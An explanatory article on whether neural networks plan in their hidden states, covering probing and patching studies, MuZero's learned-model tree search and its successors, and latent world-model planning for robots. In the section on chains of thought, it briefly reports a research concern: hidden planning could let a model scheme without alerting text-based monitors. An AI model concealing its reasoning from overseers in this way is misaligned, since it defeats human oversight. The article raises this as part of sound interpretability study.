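# Planning in latent space: whether neural networks simulate the future before they act

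## What planning inside a network means and how it can be detected

Planning means choosing an action by considering the situations it might lead to. A chess program does this when it works through replies and counter-replies. Latent planning is planning that a neural network carries out in its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, without writing the plan out as text. Some systems are designed to do this. The game-playing program MuZero searches through possible moves using a model of the game that it learned from play. Other networks were not built to plan, only trained to act well or to predict text. Researchers have examined the internals of some of these networks to find out whether they learned to look ahead anyway. This is hard to establish because a network that never looks ahead can behave exactly like one that does.

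### A small maze

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, suppose a robot is at a junction in a maze. A prize worth 3 points is two moves to the left, and the exit, worth 10 points, is three moves to the right. Each move subtracts 1 point, and the run ends when the robot reaches either the prize or the exit.

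The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions at the junction are left and right. The reward is the number it receives after each move. Going right brings −1, −1 and then +9, a total of 7, while going left brings −1 and +2, a total of 1. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward the robot can expect from there, and it depends on the policy: the junction is worth 7 to a robot that always turns right and 4 to one that tosses a coin. In symbols, the value of a state is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. (The maze uses γ = 1, so nothing shrinks.)

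At the junction, both first moves lose a point, so immediate reward can't guide the choice. Values can, because the next square is worth 8 on the right and 2 on the left. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, therefore treat estimating values as central to the subject.

A robot at a junction in a maze could come to turn right in several ways. One is to use a model of the maze, a function that takes a square and a move and returns the next square and the reward. The robot applies the model repeatedly down each corridor, gets a total reward of 7 for the right corridor and 1 for the other, and turns right. Each sequence of imagined steps is called a rollout. Sutton and Barto call this way of choosing decision-time planning, in which the computation starts when the agent meets a state, ends with one action, and begins again at the next state. Alver and Precup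 (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that the agent usually discards the values it has just computed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MuZero and PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies, as examples.

The robot could also use its model overnight. It simulates trips from every square and stores the resulting values, so in the morning it only has to look up 8 and 2. This method, called background planning, suits tasks that need fast responses, whereas a chess program can often search for seconds or minutes before each move. Researchers call it amortised planning when a policy reproduces the results of a search without running one.

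Or the robot may have no model at all. It has wandered the maze thousands of times, and after each move it has nudged its estimate for the square it left towards its estimate for the square it reached. For a program that learns tic-tac-toe, Sutton and Barto write the rule as

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

where s is the earlier position, s′ the later one, and α a small fraction. In the maze, the reward for the move joins V(s′) inside the brackets. The worth of the exit seeps back one square at a time until it reaches the junction. The tic-tac-toe player ends up setting multi-move traps for a shortsighted opponent, though it has no model of that opponent and never searches through sequences of moves. Methods of this sort go by the name model-free.

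All of these robots turn right. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) calls this problem behavioural underdetermination, meaning that a correct choice does not reveal the process behind it. Changing the maze helps somewhat to tell the robots apart. If someone blocks the right-hand corridor and updates the model, the robot that plans on the spot turns left at once, while the robots with stored values keep heading right until they relearn.

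However, an agent can also adapt quickly without simulating the future. Sion's example is the successor representation, a stored table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each other state. The agent multiplies expected visits by rewards to calculate values. If the exit's prize falls from 10 points to 1, a robot with this table can recalculate the values and prefer the left without simulating a walk.

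### Layers, tokens and hidden states

Real systems replace the table of values with a neural network. The input enters as a vector and passes through a series of layers, each of which transforms it by arithmetic with weights set during training. The vector at any point in this process is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation. One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass.

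A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a hidden state for every position in the text at every layer. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write this state as h with subscripts ℓ for the layer and i for the position. Components called attention heads carry information only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In terms of the maze, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the probabilities are the policy.

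During its main training, the model processes existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Later positions can draw on earlier hidden states, so a computation that does not help predict the next token may still reduce the error five tokens later. The architecture therefore leaves room for planning, even though next-token training appears to encourage short-sightedness, as Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Internal Planning in Language Models*.

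Language models can also plan in readable text, by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) analyses models that use a latent chain of thought, a form between hidden and written planning. After the prompt, the network feeds its latest hidden state (or a transformed copy of it) back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps, and only then produces words.

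Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting monitors that rely on its text. A written plan is also not a reliable record of an internal one. Sion notes that a model may write that another route exists without having simulated that route while making its choice.

### Four questions

A network can hold information about the future without using it, and can use it without planning in any interesting sense. Four questions, each asking for more than the one before, keep these cases apart:

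1. Can the future be read from the hidden state?
2. Does changing that information change later behaviour?
3. Does the information shape the steps in between?
4. Does the network generate several futures, evaluate them and compare them?

A system's future actions can be readable from its internal state even when it does no planning. A robot with the fixed rule "always turn right" follows a perfectly predictable route without considering anything. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many of its future tokens from its hidden states, but the task requires no planning because each number is just the previous one plus two.

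Some research nonetheless treats predictability as the sign of planning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models generate series of random samples and measured how much of the variation in future tokens their hidden states could explain. As context accumulated, that share rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and approached 1.0 for a Qwen model. The paper interprets the rise as stronger planning, which may be right, but outputs that settle into a regular pattern would produce the same rise, as the counting example shows.

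A change in behaviour is better evidence of planning, but it can also be insufficient. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin in its hidden state at the word "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two words later. This would show that the model was using the information. But the choice of "is" probably didn't depend on it, because a model can predict that word without knowing the capital.

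If a maze's exit is locked and the key is in the left-hand corridor, a robot that goes left for the key and then returns is taking steps that make sense only because of the locked door. A language model's choice of article can similarly depend on a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen found that some models write "an" rather than "a" partly because a representation of "accountant" is already active.

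Even this does not require more than one possible future. The classic observation of what look like alternatives comes from rats. In a 2007 experiment that Sion recounts, Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, as rats reached a difficult choice point in a maze. The position decoded from the neurons ran ahead of the rat, sometimes down one path and then down the other. The brain seems to have been generating alternatives, but the recording alone doesn't show whether it evaluated them or whether the evaluation decided the turn.

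Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. They call a planner forward-looking if its computations serve later goals, and branch-aware if it represents several plausible futures and compares them before committing to one. A hidden state that retains some trace of a second valid route meets only part of the definition of branch-aware, and showing that the model compares the routes requires separate evidence.

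### Two definitions of planning

Published definitions differ in which of these properties they require. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and concluded that it plans even though it has no built-in model of the game. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning required an agent to consult an explicit world model, so they would have excluded this one.

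Bush and colleagues loosened that requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can make the predictions in any way, but the definition excludes background planning. They point to similar definitions in classical AI, which treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and in neuroscience, where planning means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

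In terms of the four questions, this definition requires information about future actions and a causal effect on behaviour. Its evaluation clause largely covers comparison, but does not require the agent to compare two complete futures. An agent that forms one route, detects that it fails and repairs it would qualify, and Bush and colleagues treat avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation.

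Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning in language models has two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to output it at some position after the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce intervening text in which the word fits. They don't count a representation as evidence of planning just because it can be read from the model's activations.

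Hanna and Ameisen's definition does not require a model to evaluate its plans. A model that settled on "accountant" at once, never represented any other word and wrote "an" to suit it would be planning by their definition but not by that of Bush and colleagues. Conversely, a chess network might evaluate two lines of play, make the first move of the better line, and compute everything afresh on its next turn. This network would meet Bush and colleagues' definition because it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. But forward planning requires that the network's representation of a later move produce that move when the time comes, and here it may not. Whether a finding of "planning" in one literature also applies in the other therefore depends on what the experiment tested.

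### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers usually read a hidden state with a probe, which is a small classifier. They run the network on many inputs, save the hidden states, and label each one with the fact of interest, such as the word that will end the line or the direction a box will move. They then train the probe on some of the labeled states and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and turn the results into one probability for each possible answer. The smallest probes in the Sokoban study have only 160 weights, because they take the 32 numbers the network holds for one square of the board and choose among five answers (up, down, left, right or never).

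Keeping a probe small limits how much it can work out by itself, and a baseline helps measure how much it still does. Bush and colleagues trained identical probes on the raw board. If these did as well as the probes on the hidden state, the network would have added nothing. Ma and Rui used ordinary prose as a control for their work on rhyme. On the prose, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did about as well as guessing from word frequencies.

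Tests for planning can still mislead. Sion used small worlds described by symbols to test whether a language model's hidden state contains the path the model did not choose. The original probe scored 0.020 on 293 matched pairs of worlds, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the observed choice. A follow-up showed that the design was flawed, because a decoder that identifies the chosen path can sometimes identify the unchosen one by elimination.

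Sion then built pairs of worlds with the same choice, the same two unchosen candidates, and bit-for-bit identical internal vectors for those candidates. The worlds in each pair differed only in the target, which was the candidate that continued onward. A decoder that receives only the unchanged items must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right in at most one of them and cannot exceed 50% accuracy. The measured accuracy was 52.1%, too close to chance to count as a detection (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations, because a failed probe rules out only what that probe could have found in that setting.

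A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Ma and Rui point out that attention may copy information about a rhyme to the line break, where a probe finds it, even though no later computation uses that copy.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Ma and Rui gave a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which calls for a rhyme such as "night", and separately gave it a line with a different ending sound. They replaced the hidden state at one layer and position in the first run with the corresponding state from the second, then let the model continue. If the new line rhymes with the second ending, the replaced state carried information that the output depends on. They repeated this for each layer at two positions, the last word of the line and the line break, with 20 continuations for each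 of five pairs of prompts in their main tests. Rhyme information could be read at the line break in the largest models of all three families they studied, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there.

Patching replaces a whole vector, so it cannot show which part of the contents caused the effect or whether the network evaluated any alternatives. A null result also applies only to the location patched. For example, the other models in Ma and Rui's study did use the rhyme, but they took it directly from the last word of the first line.

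Steering makes a more selective change. A linear probe has a direction in hidden-state space for each answer it can give. Bush and colleagues added one of these directions to the hidden state at a chosen square to push the agent towards a different route. As a control, they also added random directions of similar size.

Hanna and Ameisen worked with features, directions that each stand for one recognisable concept. They obtained these features from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate one component of a language model while keeping most of their internal numbers at zero, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. They set a feature such as "accountant" to zero, or multiplied it by five, and measured the change in the model's next word. Boosting random features did not give the same improvement. For rhymes, they multiplied the old sound's features by −3 and the new sound's by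 7, values they chose by manual search. In a further experiment on story text, the results were sensitive to the strength of this steering. Strong enough steering can make a model produce a word it had not planned, so it cannot show that the network enters the same state in its ordinary operation.

Comparing futures is a process, but all of these tools act on single states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes identifying what a model represents from explaining how it transforms and combines that information across layers. One way to study the process is to make the task require more search and check whether the internal computation changes accordingly. This is one of the contrasts Sion has proposed but not yet run. Bush and colleagues' agent performs several rounds of internal computation before each move, so they could apply the same probe after every round and look for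 routes that grew, failed and gave way to others. They could then steer the agent to test whether those routes governed its actions.

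## Tree search over learned hidden states

MuZero's designers wrote a search into the program, so no probe is needed to find out whether it plans. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching with the rules of each game built in. MuZero has to learn a replacement for the rules. The positions it searches are hidden states, and its training does not require them to resemble a chessboard, so it is less clear what the program simulates.

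### The learned model

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks.

The representation function, h, converts past observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Go, the input is the last eight board positions. In Atari games, it consists of the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them, which h compresses from about 1.2 million numbers to 9,216.

The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The superscript counts imagined steps, so s² is the hidden state after two imagined actions.

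The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

MuZero applies its representation function h once to the current position, then searches using only hidden states. To consider a move, a reply and a further move, it applies its dynamics function g three times without reconstructing the board.

AlphaZero used the rules to compute the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the actual position. Deeper in the search, it relies on the prediction network f, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in play. The search can continue past checkmate, where the networks are trained to keep predicting the same result.

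### Selection, expansion and backup

A typical chess position has about 30 possible moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 800,000 sequences. MuZero therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possibilities one node at a time and concentrates on the promising parts. The nodes are hidden states and the branches are actions. For each action a at a node s, the program stores the number of visits N(s,a), the mean value Q(s,a) of those visits, and a prior probability P(s,a) that comes from f. Each pass through the tree is called a simulation and has three stages.

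In the selection stage, the program starts at the root, which represents the current position. It repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches an action it has not yet tried from that node. The score, known as pUCT, is

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)],

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all the actions at s. The Q term favours actions that have led to good states. The rest of the formula favours actions with a high prior and few visits, so it pushes the search towards plausible moves that it has neglected. MuZero sets c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, which keeps the bracket close to 1.25. Even after 800 visits it has only reached 1.29.

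In the expansion stage, MuZero adds one node by applying g to the untried action, which gives a reward and a new hidden state. It then applies f to that state to get a policy and a value. The policy supplies the priors for the new node's own actions, whose visit counts and values start at zero. MuZero evaluates the new node with its learned value function, whereas older forms of Monte Carlo tree search played random moves from it, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) points out.

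In the backup stage, the program updates every action on the path it has just followed. For each one it computes a total, G, from the predicted rewards along the rest of the path and the value of the new node, all discounted by γ. It averages this into the stored value and adds one to the count:

Q ← (N·Q + G) / (N + 1),  N ← N + 1.

MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. This keeps the two parts of the selection score comparable, since Atari scores can run into the thousands, whereas priors never exceed 1.

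### Four simulations by hand

Suppose a game has two actions in every state, left and right. It gives no reward before the end, γ is 1, and values are chances of winning, so we can skip the rescaling. At the root, f assigns a prior of 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Value of new node | Left: visits, Q | Right: visits, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
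| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.10 | 1, 0.10 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.500 | right | 0.70 | 1, 0.10 | 1, 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 1.054 | right, right | 0.90 | 1, 0.10 | 2, 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 1.089 | right, right, left | 0.60 | 1, 0.10 | 3, 0.73 |

Before the first simulation there are no visits, so the square root is zero and the scores tie. Say the program breaks ties by taking the higher prior, so it tries left. The function f gives the resulting state a value of only 0.10.

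In the second simulation, left scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 1/2 × 1.25 = 0.475 and right scores 0 + 0.4 × 1/1 × 1.25 = 0.500, so the program chooses right and adds a node worth 0.70. The third simulation chooses right again. That node is already in the tree, so the program selects a second action from there and adds a node worth 0.90, which raises right's average to 0.80. The fourth simulation goes one step deeper and reaches a less favourable state, which lowers the average to 0.73.

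The search ends with one visit to left and three to right. The program chooses its move in proportion to these counts, so it plays right with probability 3/4, although its policy network had preferred left. Visit counts are a safer guide than Q alone because a high Q may come from a single evaluation that was too high by chance, whereas an action gets many visits only if its average value stays high as the search goes deeper.

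More generally, MuZero chooses each action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where T is a temperature. In Atari training, T falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In this example, those drops would raise the chance of playing right to 90% and then to nearly 99%.

MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the move, it encodes the new observation with h and searches again. Because each search compares several futures, MuZero meets the most demanding of the four tests for planning.

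### Where the training targets come from

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains on short stretches of them. For a stretch that begins at time t, h encodes the observations up to t. Then g processes the next five actions that the program actually played, with no access to the observations that followed. At each step, training compares the model's predictions with the record of the game. The loss, with K = 5, is

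Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [Lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + Lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖².

Each L measures the error between a target and a prediction, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The reward target, u, is the reward observed in the game. Board games give no reward before the end, so MuZero leaves this term out for them. The policy target, π, is the distribution of visits from the search at that step, such as 25% left and 75% right.

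The value target, z, depends on the type of game. In board games it is the final result: −1, 0 or +1. An Atari game can last for half an hour, so MuZero adds up the next n = 10 rewards and completes the sum with the search's own estimate, ν, of the position it has reached by then:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ.

Training on the example would raise f's prior for right, so the next search from a similar position would start from a better guess. The policy gradually absorbs the results of earlier searches, so MuZero combines decision-time planning with amortised planning. After training, it played Atari games well even when it followed the policy network alone.

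### Value equivalence

MuZero's loss does not compare hidden states with observations. Suppose the maze from the previous section had patterned wallpaper. MuZero's model could stop representing the pattern after one imagined step without increasing the loss, whereas a model trained to predict images would have to use capacity on it. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe such a model as value equivalent, meaning that a sequence of actions starting from the same real state earns the same total reward in the model as in the environment.

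Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function v that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead:

T[v](s) = E[r + γv(s′)].

The expectation is over the actions a given policy may choose and the states s′ that may follow, so each policy has its own T. For a chosen set of policies and functions, a model is value equivalent to the environment if its T gives the same result as the environment's for every policy and function in the set.

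The more policies and functions a model must agree with the environment on, the less freedom it has. In an environment with ten states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free entries. If the model must agree on two independent policies and five independent functions, a bound proved by Grimm and colleagues leaves it at most 100 degrees of freedom. With ten functions it has none, so only a perfect model is acceptable.

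That result seems to undermine the idea, because a model that must satisfy every possible v can't ignore the wallpaper. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give the correct value function for each policy. Many different models can meet this condition even when it covers all policies, and a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard.

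However, the guarantee of optimality assumes that the model evaluates every deterministic policy correctly, and MuZero trains on games played by its own successive policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* found that the trained models did not generalise well enough to evaluate other policies. This limits what planning can add, because search is useful when it departs from what the current policy would do.

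*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that the dynamics network became less accurate over longer simulations, and that it learned better hidden states in board games than in Atari games. MuZero still played effectively because the search corrected for some of the errors, plausibly because the backup averages many evaluations, which limits the effect of one bad prediction.

### Earlier networks with built-in planning

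MuZero drew on several years of work on networks that plan with models trained for the purpose. In 2016 Tamar, Wu and colleagues, in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a classical planning algorithm out of standard network layers. Value iteration computes the value of every state by repeating the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

On a grid, each square's new value depends only on nearby squares, so a convolutional layer (which applies the same small filter at every location) can compute the part in brackets, with one channel per action. The maximum over channels is then the square's new value. The network learns to produce a reward map from an image of the maze and repeats these two operations a fixed number of times. It generalised to unfamiliar mazes better than networks without the planning layers. But it has to compute a value for every state at once, which is practical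 only when the states are few and have a simple layout.

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) replaced the grid with an abstract hidden state. Each internal step produces a reward, a discount and a value, and training requires only that their combined total match the true value. An internal step need not correspond to a step in real time. In 13-by-13 mazes, the predictron had to predict the path of a fixed policy. It built the path piece by piece, often adding several moves per internal step, even though its training data contained only completed paths. It had no actions to choose from, so it could evaluate a policy but not improve one.

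*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions. The network expands the four best options at each of the first three levels of a lookahead tree and only the best one after that. It uses the results to choose actions and compute training targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider it perhaps MuZero's closest precursor, although it doesn't predict a policy, so it has no priors to guide its search.

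*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced TreeQN, which places the whole search tree inside the network. TreeQN expands every action to a fixed depth, and training sends the error back through all the branches to adjust the weights. The model therefore learns to work well in the same search that will use it. MuZero's search is too large and selective to train this way. Its training sends the error back only through the sequence of actions the program played, and the search influences training through the targets.

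### The 2019 results

With 800 simulations per move for both programs, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though its search had no access to the rules. Its Go network was also smaller, with 16 blocks of layers compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of g may deepen the analysis of a position, with the hidden state carrying the earlier computation forward.

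MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% after 20 billion frames of play, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which has no model of the game, reached 1,921% after 37.5 billion frames.

A version called MuZero Reanalyze learned from far less play. It searches stored positions again with the latest network, which gives new policy targets for old games. After 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with the same amount of data.

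Despite these medians, the main version of MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where human testers averaged 4,753 points, and did worse than random play in Skiing. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari scores with an agent that learns a similar model during training but acts directly from its policy, so high scores do not prove that an agent needs to search when it acts.

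### Games of chance

MuZero's dynamics function returns only one next state for each action. In backgammon, any of 21 distinct dice rolls can follow a move, so one hidden state would have to represent all the positions that might result. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. One function computes an afterstate, the situation after the player's move but before the dice roll. Another assigns probabilities to a set of chance codes, and the dynamics function combines the afterstate with one code to produce the next state. In the search tree, nodes where pUCT selects an action alternate with nodes where the program samples a code according to its probability.

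No one assigns the codes meanings in advance. During training, an encoder network reads later observations and assigns a code to what happened, and extra loss terms teach the model to predict these codes. The trained model spread its probability over 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct dice rolls, and concentrated it on one in Go, which involves no chance. The model therefore recovered part of the game's structure, even though its hidden states need not resemble the game.

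Stochastic MuZero far outperformed the original MuZero in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. In backgammon, it used a much smaller search to beat the top setting of the program GNUbg, which searches several million positions on average.

### Searching with few simulations

A very short search can make a policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses its two simulations to try the two most likely actions will choose one of them and earn 0.

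Their version, Gumbel MuZero, changes how the search chooses actions at the root. It adds a random number ξ(a), drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each prior and keeps the few actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing several different actions at random according to the policy, so an unlikely action sometimes gets a turn. After the search has estimated the value q of each, the program plays the action with the highest

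ξ(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)),

where σ is an increasing function. Without the σ term, this choice would be an ordinary random draw from the policy. The σ term can only replace that draw with an action of equal or higher value, so the average result cannot fall. In the example, the best action is among the two sampled actions about 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough for value to outweigh the rest, the average rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

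When more simulations are available, the program divides them by sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, it runs 50 simulations across all 16, discards the worse half, runs 50 across the remaining eight, and continues until one is left. The training target also changes, from visit counts to a policy computed from the priors and the values, in which untried actions receive an estimate of the policy's average value. Danihelka and colleagues matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and improved on them substantially with few simulations.

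The argument that the average cannot fall assumes that the values are correct. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a policy that is better according to approximate search values may not be better in the actual environment.

### Learning from two hours of play

AlphaZero played 21 million games in training. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to match that. They wanted a program that could learn an Atari game from about two hours of play. They found that MuZero did poorly with so little data, so they made three changes to it to create EfficientZero.

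A consistency loss matters most for the question of what MuZero simulates. After g predicts the next hidden state, training pulls that prediction towards the hidden state that h computes from the actual next observation. This target has at least several hundred dimensions, so it gives the model much more to learn from than a reward, which is a single number and often zero.

EfficientZero also predicts the sum of rewards over several imagined steps instead of each reward separately. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will soon lose the point, but hard to predict the exact frame. Finally, EfficientZero uses the learned model to correct its value targets, because the rewards in stored games come from older, weaker policies and can mislead the current one.

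EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% of human performance and a median of 109% on a standard set of Atari games. DQN, an early agent with no model of the games, reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% using 500 times as much data.

The consistency loss departs from pure value equivalence by tying the imagined state to what the program will observe. Farquhar and colleagues had tried a similar term in TreeQN and found no benefit, while Ye and colleagues found theirs critical to EfficientZero in most environments with images and little data. The amount of data may explain the difference, because rewards and values may be enough to train a model when an agent can play for billions of frames, but not when it has two hours. The techniques also differed. TreeQN minimised the squared distance between the imagined state and the one encoded from the real observation, while EfficientZero used a more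 elaborate method from image recognition.

### The family in 2025 and 2026

The survey *World Models* (2026) lists tree search in a learned model as one of the two planning methods that have proved most effective. Newer systems mostly keep MuZero's cycle of search and training but replace individual parts.

Some variants of MuZero replace its networks. UniZero combines the three functions in a single transformer, the architecture behind language models. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) found that when such a model has to learn many games, the updates for different games interfere in the shared layers and the network loses its ability to learn. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand parts of the search tree in parallel, whereas MuZero adds one node per simulation.

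Other papers revise the search. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) builds on a method that advances a set of sampled trajectories together, and proves that the resulting method improves the policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares formulas for turning estimated values into a better policy, and tests them inside Gumbel search on board games.

Researchers have also used this search outside games. In 2022 DeepMind reported that a version of MuZero reduced the data needed for YouTube videos by an average of 4% without loss of quality. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) applies Gumbel search to optimisation problems with whole-number variables, where the solver must decide how to divide each problem into smaller ones. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies when MuZero-style learning provably works in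 the simplified setting of linear systems.

The original search needs a list of actions at every node, but the possible actions of a robot arm that can apply any amount of force at each joint can't be listed. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of candidate actions and searches only among those. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the data-efficient version to robot control, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) combines sampled candidates with Gumbel search.

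## Optimising action sequences in a latent world model

Sampling candidate actions makes tree search possible for a robot arm, but most latent planning in robotics doesn't use a tree. The planner treats a sequence of actions as one list of numbers, uses a learned model to predict the result, and adjusts the numbers until the predicted result is good.

### The planning loop

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a typical version of the loop in *DINO-WM*. The task is given as a picture of the desired result, such as a T-shaped block in its target position.

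1. An encoder network converts the current camera image into a hidden state z₀ and the goal picture into a hidden state z_g.
2. The planner draws N action sequences of length H at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. For each sequence, a dynamics model p predicts one hidden state after another, ẑₜ₊₁ = p(ẑₜ, aₜ), starting from ẑ₀ = z₀.
4. Each sequence gets a cost, which is the squared distance between its last predicted state and the goal: C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².
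5. The planner keeps the K cheapest sequences and refits the Gaussian to them, so that its mean and variance become theirs.
6. After several rounds of steps 2 to 5, the robot executes the first action or the first few. The camera takes a new picture and the process starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997. Control engineers call step 6 model predictive control and have used it since the 1970s. If a task provides rewards instead of a goal image, the planner sums the predicted rewards along each rollout and looks for the highest total.

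Replanning makes success much more likely. When Zhou and colleagues executed whole plans without taking new observations, a simulated ball reached its goal in a maze 80% of the time, and an agent that had to pass through a door in a wall succeeded 74% of the time. With replanning, the success rates rose to 98% and 96%.

Like MuZero, a system of this kind plans by design, since it generates, scores and compares many futures. But it runs each action sequence through the model separately, even when two begin with the same action, whereas a search tree would store their shared first step once.

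### One round by hand

Suppose a cart stands on a track and has to come to rest 2 metres to the right. Suppose also that the encoder outputs two numbers, the cart's position and speed, so the current state is (0, 0) and the goal is (2, 0). Each action is added to the speed, and the cart then moves by its new speed. After two actions, a₁ and a₂, the model predicts a speed of a₁ + a₂ and a position of 2a₁ + a₂. The planner starts with a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each action, and draws six sequences.

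| a₁, a₂ | Predicted position | Predicted speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 0, −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |

The sequence (0.5, 1) gets the cart to the right place, but the cart is moving much too fast when it arrives. The planner keeps the two sequences with the lowest cost. Their mean is (1.5, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each action. This mean sequence has a cost of 0.25, which is lower than that of any of the six. The centre of the original distribution, doing nothing, has a cost of 4. The next round samples around (1.5, −1) and has a fair chance of landing near the exact solution, (2, −2), in which the cart accelerates and then brakes.

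If planning stopped here, the cart would carry out only the first action, 1.5. If friction then held it to a position of 1.3, the next plan would start from that observed position, so the model's prediction error would not carry over.

The Gaussian can also shrink too early around a mediocre plan. Larger samples help, and some planners reset to the original wide distribution after every real action.

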